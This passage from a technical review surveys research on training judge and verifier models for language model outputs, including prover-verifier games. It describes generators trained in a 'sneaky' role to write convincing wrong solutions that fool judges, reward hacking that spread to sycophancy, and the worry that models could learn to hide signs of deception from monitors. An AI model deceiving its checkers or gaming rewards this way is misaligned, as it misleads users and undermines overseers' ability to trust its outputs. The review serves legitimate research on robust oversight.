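Much of the disagreement with the bug-fixing result arises because the answers labeled "expert" on DeepMath and Countdown are also correct. On DeepMath, they are the reference answers. On Countdown, they are solutions by GPT-5, and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles GPT-5 could not solve.

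Suppose the expert always gives the one correct answer and the generator gives it with probability a. The optimal discriminator then scores the correct answer 1/(1 + a) and every wrong answer 0. The correct answer scores 0.83 if the generator gives it 20% of the time and 0.53 if the generator gives it 90% of the time, but it ranks first in both cases, whichever answer the generator gives most often. The misconception example differs because the people in it gave the wrong answer 70% of the time.

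The discriminator can also rely less on style here, because it compares final answers without their reasoning, and a number or short expression leaves little room for style. By contrast, a corrected program can be written in many ways, and people's corrections look alike in ways unrelated to whether they work.

The format of the task also helps. RARO's discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call a critic, sees an expert answer and a generated answer side by side and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. It earns 1 for picking correctly, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so a tie has the highest expected reward whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. It should therefore declare a tie if the two answers are identical, because that chance is then 50%. If they differ on a question with one correct answer, it earns the full reward by working out which is correct.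 A tie also earns the generator 0.6, so the generator is rewarded for a correct answer even though that answer is labelled "generated".

RARO's critic also writes out its reasoning before it decides, whereas the bug-fixing discriminator outputs a score directly. When Cai and colleagues removed this reasoning, the critic output a tie every time, and accuracy on DeepMath with a smaller generator fell from 41.3% to 35.9%. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when they showed the critic one answer at a time instead of a pair. But the two papers differ in task, input and format at once, so we can't tell from their results which difference matters most.

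The replay buffer, a store of past answers on which the critic keeps training, was also necessary. Without it, accuracy was 35.4%, and the generator appeared to cycle through tricks that the critic no longer detected. A discriminator trained only on the latest answers may therefore judge earlier kinds of mistake poorly.

This experiment also measured selection, which the bug-fixing experiment did not. The critic compares 16 candidate answers two at a time in a knockout tournament, voting four times on each pair. Accuracy rose from 57.8% with one candidate to 68.4% with 16 on DeepMath, and from 54.4% to 75.0% on Countdown. The tournament includes no expert answers, so the critic always chooses between two generated ones.

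The Countdown result is the stronger evidence that the critic learned to check answers. On Countdown, a generator that had only imitated expert answers gained less than two points from a tournament with the same settings. On DeepMath, however, a generator that had imitated expert answers and written explanations, without adversarial training, rose from 48.6% to 58.4%. The adversarial labels may therefore explain only part of RARO's similar gain. Cai and colleagues do not compare the tournament with a majority vote over the same candidates. That comparison matters because the critic and the generator are the same model, so a critic that solves the problem again and prefers the candidate that agrees with its own answer may partly reproduce the generator's majority.

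In poetry, the expert label does not indicate a correct answer. The experts were published poets, and GPT-5 compared each generated poem with the human one. RARO's 7-billion-parameter generator won 25% of these comparisons, against 5.9% for the best alternative. The critic's reward had helped train a better generator, but using the critic to choose among 16 poems left the win rate at 25%, the same as for a single sample. This selection did raise a separate quality score from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

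### Changing the labels and keeping the demonstrations

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most direct comparison of labels. They started with human solutions to the school arithmetic problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected, and trained judges with three kinds of label:

- expert solutions are positive and generated solutions are negative;
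- generated solutions count as positive if their final answer matches the expert's, and as negative otherwise;
- the labels are as in the previous case, and corrupted copies of expert solutions are added as negatives.

The corruptions change an arithmetic sign or a number, or swap the final answer with an intermediate one. They leave the human style intact, so the discriminator can no longer use it to identify positive examples.

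When the expert's answer is also the answer key, as it is here, a match with it is a correctness label, though Fanconi and colleagues describe this matching as weak supervision that needs no verifier. The table gives the results for a generator with 3 billion parameters. The ranking figure is the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

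| Labels | Correct ranked above incorrect | Gain from selection by score | Correlation of score with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against generated | 62% | 4 points | 0.18 |
| Matching against non-matching answer | 77% | 8 points | 0.47 |
| Matching labels plus corrupted expert solutions | 78–85% | 10–18 points | 0.54 |

The judge learned a little about correctness from the labels that separate experts from the generator, as the case where experts are always right suggests it should. But style was evidently an easier cue. With the full set of corruptions, the correlation between the score and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

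The rows are not a perfectly controlled comparison, because each judge also trained its own generator and so ranked a different pool of candidates. Accuracy before selection was 31% with the expert-against-generated labels and 56% to 58% with the others. The difference in ranking is probably too large for the different pools to explain fully, but scoring one fixed set of candidates with all the judges would test this.

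Better ranking came with less reliable probabilities. The average gap between the judge's predicted probability and the actual share of correct solutions was 8 points with the expert-against-generated labels, 22 with matching labels and as much as 34 with corruptions. One likely reason is that expert and corrupted solutions make the proportion of positive examples in training differ from the proportion in selection. A system can still use these scores to pick the best candidate, but it should recalibrate them before applying a fixed cutoff, such as refusing to answer below 0.5.

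Across three datasets and three generators, selection with the matching and corruption labels beat a random choice among 16 candidates in 26 of 27 settings. Selection by score did best with few candidates, majority voting improved as the number of candidates grew, and a vote weighted by the scores did best overall.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the judge can locate the error in a solution. They planted one error in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in score. In the best case, the drop was within seven tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) of the error 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The planted errors were changed signs and numbers, the same kinds used as negatives in training, so the result shows that the judge learned those corruptions well but is weaker evidence that it can locate the mistakes generators make on their own.

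A label can apply to a whole solution or to every token in it. If it applies to every token, the correct opening steps of a failed solution are labeled negative. The best possible score at a token is then the probability that a solution with this beginning belongs to the positive class, which is harder to estimate than the correctness of a finished solution. In the arithmetic experiments, a generator with 7 billion parameters reached 85.8% when the discriminator scored finished solutions and 38.4% when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this instability to the discriminator's mistakes, which token-level scoring amplifies. Another generator dropped only from 90.4% to 89.6%.

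### Training on both kinds of label

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines the two targets in one discriminator. A generator writes a long solution to a mathematics problem, and the system cuts it into slices of at most about 320 tokens. The discriminator, another language model, labels each slice sound or unsound. The generator's reward is the share of slices labeled sound, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

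The discriminator's reward has two parts. The first is the adversarial objective, with slices of reference solutions in place of human answers. The second, which has half the weight, measures how often the discriminator's verdict on a slice agrees with whether the whole solution reached the correct answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this second part is noisy, because it treats a sound step in a failed solution as an error.

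The two parts can push a slice's score in opposite directions, since a sound slice by the generator counts as "generated" in the adversarial part and "correct" in the agreement part. If a slice has become equally common in reference and generated solutions, the adversarial part alone would give it a score of 0.5. Adding the agreement part moves the best score to 0.56 if generated solutions with this slice always succeed, and to 0.44 if they always fail. The correctness labels thus still produce a difference in score when the adversarial labels no longer do, though with these weights the difference is small.

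Liu and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using a 7-billion-parameter generator. The table gives the generator's accuracy in per cent on each year's 30 AIME problems, averaged over 30 runs. Every row below the starting model's includes the reward for a correct final answer.

| Training of the generator | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final-answer reward only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
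| Plus a fixed, general-purpose critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Plus a fixed discriminator tuned to judge slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Plus a discriminator trained on agreement with correctness | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Plus a discriminator trained on reference against generated | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Plus a discriminator trained on both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The adversarial labels did slightly better than the correctness labels, which is surprising after the bug-fixing result. Their lead on AIME 2024 was 0.8 points, or about a quarter of one problem, which is too small to show which kind of label is better. The discriminator had also learned from o4-mini's yes-or-no judgements of soundness before adversarial training began, so it could already judge correctness to some extent. The dataset's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than the generator, so a slice that resembles them may well contain better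 mathematics.

In a further experiment, the generator wrote only the first three slices of each solution and trained on the discriminator's scores for them, with no reward for the final answer. It reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 56.3% when trained on the final-answer reward alone. A discriminator's scores can therefore improve a generator even when its final answers aren't checked during that stage of training, at least if the discriminator has first learned to judge soundness.

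All of these figures measure the generator. The discriminator isn't used after training, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often it would select a correct candidate. A reward can improve a generator by encouraging useful reasoning habits and still be a poor way to choose between two finished answers, as RARO's results on poetry suggest. The table therefore doesn't show whether adversarial labels, correctness labels or both produce the best selector.

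The same system learns style when its labels are about style. Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell solutions by Google's Gemini from those by DeepSeek, and used it to train the generator to reason like Gemini. The generator never saw Gemini's solutions directly. Human experts could tell its reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% of the time afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

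## Training a judge against convincing wrong answers

A judge trained on accurate correctness labels can still learn the shortcut of favouring typical answers. This shortcut fails when a generator writes wrong answers that look as typical and careful as right ones. As the judge learns to reject one kind of convincing mistake, the generator learns to produce another. This method is called a *prover-verifier game*, with the generator as the prover and the judge as the verifier.

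### Which player commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes/no questions. The judge is limited in what it can compute or see, and it earns reward for answering correctly. The generator is more capable and earns reward whenever the judge answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. It therefore does best by sending evidence the judge can check when the correct answer is yes, and by misleading the judge when it is no.

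Whether the judge gets useful evidence depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose the generator commits first and the correct answer is yes for half the questions. The judge can then learn how often each message goes with a true yes. The generator's loss on a question is −log p, where p is the probability that the judge gives to yes. If the messages carry no information, the judge's best estimate is always 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If they let the judge give 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, the average loss rises to 1.20, because −log p grows quickly as p approaches 0. The generator therefore minimizes its loss by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that people can't tell what is true.

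If the judge commits first, it can choose a rule that accepts only valid evidence. The generator can then do no better than to send valid evidence wherever it exists, and a judge that foresees this has a reason to choose the rule. Anil and colleagues prove that when the judge commits first and sees the question only afterwards, the equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither player gains by changing, given the order of moves) are exactly the working proof systems. A judge that knew the question beforehand could commit to the right answer and ignore the evidence. If both players commit at the same time, a working proof system is still an equilibrium, but so is a useless arrangement in which the judge ignores every message.

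In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, a small image contains a red or a blue plus sign. The judge can see only part of the image, and the generator advises it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the judge and attacked it, either by training the generator further or by optimising the generator's messages directly. The judge still rejected nearly all false claims, while a judge trained with a generator that always cooperated accepted every false claim under the same attacks.

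They recommend this frozen test because high accuracy during training can be misleading. The judge may have learned a "tell", a feature of the generator's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer.

### One round with language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought the game to school arithmetic at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to the collection of Cobbe and colleagues and divided the problems into two halves, one for training the judge and one for training the generator. Each round then has three steps:

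1. The judge starts from its original weights and trains on solutions to its half of the problems. In round 0, the untrained generator writes all of these solutions. In later rounds, solutions by the generators of earlier rounds replace some of them.
2. The judge stays fixed while the generator, also starting from its original weights, trains on the other half. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role it should write correct solutions that the judge accepts, and in the *sneaky* role it should write incorrect ones that the judge accepts.
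3. The new generator's solutions join the pool for the next judge.

Only the pool of solutions changes from round to round. Every judge gets the same amount of training and the same number of solutions per problem, so if a later judge is harder to fool, it is because of the content of its examples. Keeping solutions from all earlier rounds stops the judge from forgetting old mistakes, a problem Cai and colleagues had when they removed their replay buffer.

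The judge learns from pairs of solutions to one problem, a correct one and an incorrect one. Training maximises

average of log σ(V(x, correct) − V(x, incorrect)) − λ × average of V(x, z)²,

where V is the judge's score and σ is the same function as in preference training. The labels are different, because a solution counts as better only if its final answer matches the known one. The term with λ keeps the scores near zero, since comparisons alone do not fix their level. In preliminary trials, training the judge to predict correct or incorrect for one solution at a time worked about as well.

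To compute the generator's reward, Kirchner and colleagues first take each solution's score and subtract the average for a batch of solutions written for the same problem in the same role. The reward depends on this relative score and on whether the solution fits its role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky). The table gives three examples.

| Score relative to the batch average | Reward if the solution fits the role | Reward if it does not |
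|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

This reward prioritizes convincing the judge over fitting the role. A helpful generator gets −1 for a correct solution that scores slightly below average, but only −0.5 for a wrong one that scores slightly above it. Kirchner and colleagues chose this priority because training worked better with it.

### Completeness, soundness and the theorem

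Kirchner and colleagues define the game's two goals for a judge v that returns a number between 0 and 1. Let h be the helpful generator and H the class of generators that might try to fool the judge.

- *Completeness*: for every question x, the solution h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every generator s in H and every question x, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

These definitions leave a gap that matters for selection, because completeness covers only the helpful generator's solutions. A judge could satisfy both conditions and still reject a correct candidate that another generator wrote in a different style.

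Their theorem assumes that any solution that fits the role earns more reward than any that does not, and that among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more. Completeness and soundness then hold exactly when the judge and the two roles are in an equilibrium of the game in which the judge commits first. In outline, if the judge accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky generator could earn more by switching to it, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

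The theorem assumes that H contains every deterministic mapping from questions to solutions. Soundness then requires the judge to reject every possible wrong solution, which no trained judge can be expected to do. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models choose their words partly at random and can represent only some of these mappings. The proof also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on either role's solutions at equilibrium, which may be beyond a small judge's ability. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

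The training procedure also departs from the theory in two ways. The reward in the table breaks the first condition, because a solution that fits the role can earn less than one that does not. The theory also assumes that the judge chooses its rule by predicting how the generator will respond, but in practice the judge is trained on attacks from earlier rounds and not on the ones it will face next. The evidence that the method works therefore has to come from experiments.

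### How hard the later judges are to fool

In each round the sneaky generator eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful generator's correct ones, but this took more training steps in later rounds. The increase could have been a side effect of using one set of weights for both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers, some only for the sneaky role and others only to score high. These also generally needed more steps against later judges. The results depended strongly on the judge's size, measured by the computation used to pretrain it.

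| Judge's compute relative to the generator's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training is unstable and the generator's solutions become confused and repetitive |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three kinds of attacker still succeed until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attacker succeeds after round 0 within 8,000 training steps |
| Equal | Later judges are no harder to fool, and the generator's solutions are accurate but hard to follow |

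Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest judge can't check the solutions. With an equally large judge, the sneaky generator may be able to predict the judge's mistakes. But they tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the 1/1,000 judge and reused it for the other sizes, so poor settings may also have contributed to the failures of the smallest and largest judges. The 1/100 judge succeeded against three kinds of attacker with a limited budget, but the researchers did not try attacks that use the judge's internal workings, and they note that no simple test covers every possible sneaky generator.

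They also measured how well the judge selects answers, using *balanced best-of-n*. The judge chooses among n candidates, of which exactly half are correct, so a random choice is right 50% of the time however accurate the generator is. To fill the larger pools, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem and kept only problems with at least n/2 correct and n/2 incorrect ones. Accuracy rose from round to round, and this can't be just because the generator was writing more correct solutions, as it could be in an ordinary best-of-n test.

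The candidates may also have become easier to judge. Each round's judge chose among solutions from that round's helpful generator, which had been trained to make its correct solutions convincing. Giving every judge the same candidates would separate this effect from any improvement in the judges. Balancing correct and incorrect candidates also doesn't separate correctness from popularity. All the correct candidates in a pool share one final answer, while the incorrect ones may have many, so the correct answer is always at least tied for the most common.

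### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues also wanted solutions to be easy for people to check. A generator trained only to reach the right answer became very accurate, but it began solving each problem several times and its text became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the untrained generator's.

In the main study, 75 people gave 15,983 judgements, also with a 45-second limit. Their accuracy and speed on the helpful generator's solutions improved over the rounds, until its solutions were as easy to check as the untrained generator's and more often correct. The helpful generator remained less accurate than the generator trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

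The claim that sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect has weaker support. Kirchner and colleagues base it on a pilot study with ten participants and a one-minute limit, and they describe the study as potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain why they caught fewer errors in later rounds, though practice should have helped them catch more. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the solutions do suggest that the flaws became more local, because the worst portion of a sneaky solution stayed very poor while the average portion improved.

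The printed examples fit this. A solution from round 1 speculates about why a boy wants to sell lemonade and whether his relatives pressured him. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution is orderly throughout but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would be enough.

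### When the two roles differ in style

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the theorem more closely. A solution that fit its role earned the judge's score, and any other solution earned a fixed penalty. The results were worse, and the number of steps needed to fool the judge did not rise consistently from round to round.

They attribute this to the two roles developing different styles. Under this reward, the sneaky generator quickly learned to write wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing. The helpful solutions were mostly correct and the sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a judge that recognised which role had written a solution could predict its label without checking any arithmetic. For example, if 95% of helpful solutions and 5% of sneaky ones are correct, recognising the role gives the right label 95% of the time. The judge can therefore learn to recognise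 the generator's style instead of errors in the solution, even when every label is accurate.

To test this, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the original reward, which puts convincing the judge first, the score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the alternative reward, the two kinds of solution remained easy to tell apart throughout training. A likely reason is that the original reward gives −1 to every unconvincing solution, so the sneaky generator can't settle into a style that the judge already rejects.

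Anyone building such a judge can use the small model as a check that takes little compute. If the small model can easily identify the role, the judge probably can too, and it may learn little about correctness from further rounds. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each role might help, because the role would then no longer predict the label. Kirchner and colleagues balanced them only for each round's generator as a whole, so the role still predicted the label.

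### Training on the judge's score alone

A simpler scheme assigns the generator no roles and trains it only to score highly with the judge, until fewer than 20% of its answers are correct. The next judge then trains on a balanced sample of the generator's correct and incorrect solutions from all stages of this training. Known answers are still used to label the solutions for the judge, but not to reward the generator. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

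Later judges in this scheme generally withstood more training before accuracy collapsed, and balanced best-of-n accuracy rose. Judges with 0.3% to 1% of the generator's compute benefited most. Resistance to the separately trained sneaky attackers improved only in some cases. Human checkers did not improve significantly over the rounds, but this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

The scheme has some appeal for someone who needs only a judge, because it produces convincing errors without telling a generator to be wrong. The generator also doesn't play separate roles, so there are no role-specific styles that could drift apart. But the scheme explores only errors that happen to raise the score, and the mixed results against sneaky attackers suggest that it misses some errors a deliberate search would find.

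### Separating the answer from its explanation

The helpful generator has to find the right answer and explain it to a weaker judge in the same text, which may be why it loses accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the two jobs to different models. They train a *solver* only to answer correctly, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solutions in a form the judge can check. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

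This also fixes the definition of completeness, which originally required the helpful generator to be right on every question. In the decoupled version, the judge must accept the translation whenever the answer is correct, but the solver may be wrong. Kim and Lee prove a corresponding theorem that the equilibria are the cases where the translator is faithful and the judge is complete and sound. As before, soundness covers every possible wrong solution.

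On 1,024 arithmetic problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A generator that Kim and Lee trained in the original way got 22.3% right. That gap is much larger than the one in the OpenAI experiment, which they give as 60% versus 80%. They suggest a reason other than the combined roles: their version of the original game gave the generator no room to reason before writing its proof.

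The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the judge in the second round than in the first, but the experiment covered only two rounds. Kim and Lee did not test the translations with people, so the claim that they are easier to check is based only on their being shorter and more orderly. They also did not measure selection among candidate answers. A system could translate each candidate and have the judge score the translations, which would also reduce differences in style between candidates. This would work only if the translator does not make wrong answers more convincing, which its training discourages by lowering its reward when it argues convincingly for a wrong answer from the solver.

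### Errors in single steps

A judge of complete solutions doesn't have to locate the error. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to individual steps instead. A sneaky generator takes a correct step from a solution and rewrites it with an error. A *critic* then reads the solution up to that point and decides whether the latest step is correct. If the critic detects the error, it receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives −1. If not, the rewards are reversed.

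No answer key exists for single steps, so Chen and colleagues label them by whether another model can reach the right answer from them. The model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if at least 75% of completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. This strict rule discards wrong steps from which the model sometimes recovers, and it could still label a valid step as wrong if the model never reaches the right answer from it.

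After two rounds, the critic's accuracy had risen from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors, and from 71.0% to 75.8% on another human-marked set. The critic and the generator began as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, so training can work with equally large players, although it failed with them in the OpenAI experiment. Unlike in that experiment, this critic writes an analysis before its verdict, and the sneaky generator began as the weaker player. The gap widened after both were updated. Because closer contests taught the critic more, Chen and colleagues matched the updated generator against the original critic to produce the second round of data.

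### Attacking reward models without known answers

The same idea can strengthen reward models for open-ended requests, where nobody can mark an answer as correct. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate generator to find responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. Its reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

provided that R₁, the score from the reward model under attack, is above its average for ordinary responses to the request. The weight λ is well above 1, so the search favours responses that the second model considers very bad. About 1,000 of these join the training data as the losing side of a comparison with an ordinary response. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

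The attacks exposed serious weaknesses in widely used reward models. For three of them, human raters agreed that the high-scoring response was worse than the ordinary one in 79% to 100% of pairs. A generator trained with a strengthened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before its quality fell, but accuracy on a standard test of reward models barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. A test on ordinary answers can therefore miss most of the benefit, because it doesn't include the kinds of answers that expose the weaknesses.

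This method uses disagreement between two reward models in place of an answer key, but disagreement is a good guide to quality only in extreme cases. Its correlation with quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the responses found by the attack. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search never finds a bad answer that both models overrate. Llama 405B, which they used as a referee, agreed with only 24% of the attacks on a reward model from its own Llama family, while human raters agreed with 83%. The referee had to give the same verdict with the responses in either order, which lowers the figure, but DeepSeek-R1 agreed with 71% under the same rule. Two judges from the same family may therefore share the errors that the method needs them to disagree about.

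*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that adversarially trained reward models are harder to exploit. Generators trained with them stayed closer to their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Increasing the adversarial training strength from medium to high made no statistically significant difference to those preferences.

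The judge can also train alongside the generator. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates both at every training step. The judge writes a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and a separate model checks each answer against it. Part of the judge's reward depends on how widely its rubric spreads the answers' scores, which keeps the rubric useful as the generator improves. But a false criterion can spread scores as widely as a true one. The main version therefore also rewards the judge when its rubric resembles those prepared in advance, and when the generator's revised answers score better on the prepared rubrics. A second version does not use prepared rubrics. Ding and colleagues report that it still brings gains, but its reward does not favour true criteria over false ones that spread the scores just as widely.

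### DeepSeekMath-V2: a judge for proofs

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so its judge has to assess the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a judge without a sneaky role. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The judge lists the issues it finds in a proof and then gives a score s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score.

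A judge can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing errors that the proof doesn't contain. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the listed errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier supplied these ratings, and the judge had been trained to increase them.

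The generator then trains with the judge's score as its reward. It must also assess its own proof, and it gets a higher reward for reporting an error than for wrongly labeling the proof correct. As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the proofs containing them become the judge's next training examples. The reward itself thus pushes the generator toward convincing wrong proofs, as it does when a generator trains on the judge's score alone.

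Marking the harder proofs by hand took too long, so Shao and colleagues automated it. The judge analyses each proof many times. If enough analyses agree on the lowest score and the meta-verifier confirms the errors they list, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a confirmed error, the proof counts as correct. In all other cases, it goes to a mathematician or is discarded. The last two rounds of training used no human labels, and in spot checks the automated marks agreed well with those of experts.

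Repeating the analysis helps with errors that the judge sometimes finds. If one analysis finds an error 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses find it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. But repetition doesn't help with an error that the judge always misses. The proof then enters the training data labeled correct, and the next judge learns to accept it.

For the hardest problems, the system keeps a pool of candidate proofs, analyses each 64 times, and revises the best ones until a proof passes all 64 checks or 16 rounds are complete. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where it scored 118 out of 120. This is good evidence for selection, because the markers were independent of the judge.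 The comparison with other companies' models on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because it used DeepSeek's own judge, which the winning generator was trained to satisfy.

Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks and that the generator usually identified the real errors in its unsuccessful proofs. They do not give the false-positive rate, the share of wrong proofs that pass all 64 checks, which a user would need to know. The final system used one model as both generator and judge, so both may miss the same errors.

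### Does the game teach deception?

A natural objection to the game is that it trains a model to deceive. The objection is especially strong for the OpenAI experiment, where the helpful and sneaky roles share one set of weights and only the prompt determines which role the model plays. The model that would answer users has therefore also practised misleading a judge. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on a model's reasoning could make it more likely to hide its intentions. They did not test whether their generator became less honest outside arithmetic.

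There is some evidence that reward hacking spreads from one kind of task to another. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a "hacker" to exploit a fixed reward model and an "auditor" to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A hacker trained to game programming tasks also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear, although it was not directly rewarded for this.

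One way to address the worry about shared weights is to keep the attacker separate. Bukharin and colleagues use a separate generator to attack their reward models, and Chen and colleagues give their sneaky generator its own weights. The judge learns from the attacker's answers, and the model that serves users never has to train on deception. The attacker still exists, though, so its developers have to control access to it or delete it. It also has to be about as capable as the generator whose answers the judge will score, or the judge will learn to resist only weaker attempts.

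Another reply is that ordinary training already rewards deception. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a generator only for a high score, it learned to write convincing wrong solutions without being told to. On this view, the game exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed in the model people use, and turns them into training examples for the judge. Beigi and colleagues' findings also support this reply, since an auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others.

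The replies are convincing if the attacker is a separate model that the developers delete after training. They are much weaker if the attacker shares weights with the generator, because the benefit to the judge then has to outweigh an unmeasured effect on the generator. Letting the judge read the generator's internal activity may not solve this, because a generator trained against that judge may learn to hide the signs of deception there as well.

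## Testing whether a judge follows truth or majority opinion

On most questions the true answer is also the popular one, so a judge can score well by following either. The tester therefore has to find or create questions where the two differ. The tester should also decide in advance which result would count against the judge, because almost any mistake is easy to blame on a hard question afterwards.

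### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a judge must choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,000 questions, and one of the two is always the generator's most frequent answer. The most frequent answer is correct on 800 questions and wrong on 200. A judge that follows truth should be about as accurate on the 200 as on the 800, while one that follows the majority should do much worse on the 200. Accuracy below 50% on the 200 would mean that the judge usually picks the most frequent answer even when it is wrong.

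| | Majority right (800) | Majority wrong (200) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 680 (85%) | 170 (85%) | 850 |
| Judge B | 784 (98%) | 66 (33%) | 850 |
| Majority vote | 800 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 800 |

Both judges score 85% overall and can be told apart only by their scores on questions the majority gets wrong. On a harder set of questions, where the majority was wrong half the time, Judge A would still score 85%, but Judge B would fall to 65.5%.

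Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count *rescues*, which replace a wrong majority answer with a correct one, and *regressions*, which do the opposite. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions. Judge A makes 170 rescues and 120 regressions, and Judge B makes 66 and 16, so each adds a net 50 correct answers. Rescues are 59% of Judge A's changes and 80% of Judge B's, so a tester who looked only at how reliable the changes are would choose Judge B, whose changes are reliable because it rarely departs from the majority.

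The tester doesn't need two groups when a judge beats the vote by a wide margin. If the judge's accuracy is J and the vote's is V, the judge must be right on at least (J − V)/(1 − V) of the questions that the vote gets wrong, even if it makes no mistakes on the others. For Judges A and B, this guarantees only 25%. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* reports a much larger lead. Its judge learns to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the answer, then scores each candidate by the average log-probability it gives to that candidate's reasoning. On Countdown puzzles, the judge's accuracy was 96.9% and the vote's was 75.3%, so the judge was right on at least 87% of the questions that the vote got wrong. Countdown answers are arithmetic expressions that a judge can check by calculating them, so the result may not carry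 over to questions without such a check.

### How many questions the test needs

A judge that guesses between two candidates is right half the time. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish it from a judge that is right on 60% of majority-wrong questions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the better judge. The usual formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 190,

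where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% power. A judge as far from guessing as Judge B, with 33%, would show up with about 65 questions.

A tester needs a much larger collection to find 190 majority-wrong questions, because in each one the majority answer must be wrong and at least one candidate must be correct. Ma and Zhang drew 16 responses per question from three open models on 150 competition problems. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and when it was wrong, a correct answer was present 43% of the time. About 9% of questions are usable at those rates, so a tester would have to start with about 2,000. The 95% interval for the 43% runs from 32% to 56%, so the starting number could be between 1,600 and 2,700. On the easier MATH problems, where Liu's pools contained 17 majority-wrong questions out of 500, a tester would have to start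 with about 5,600.

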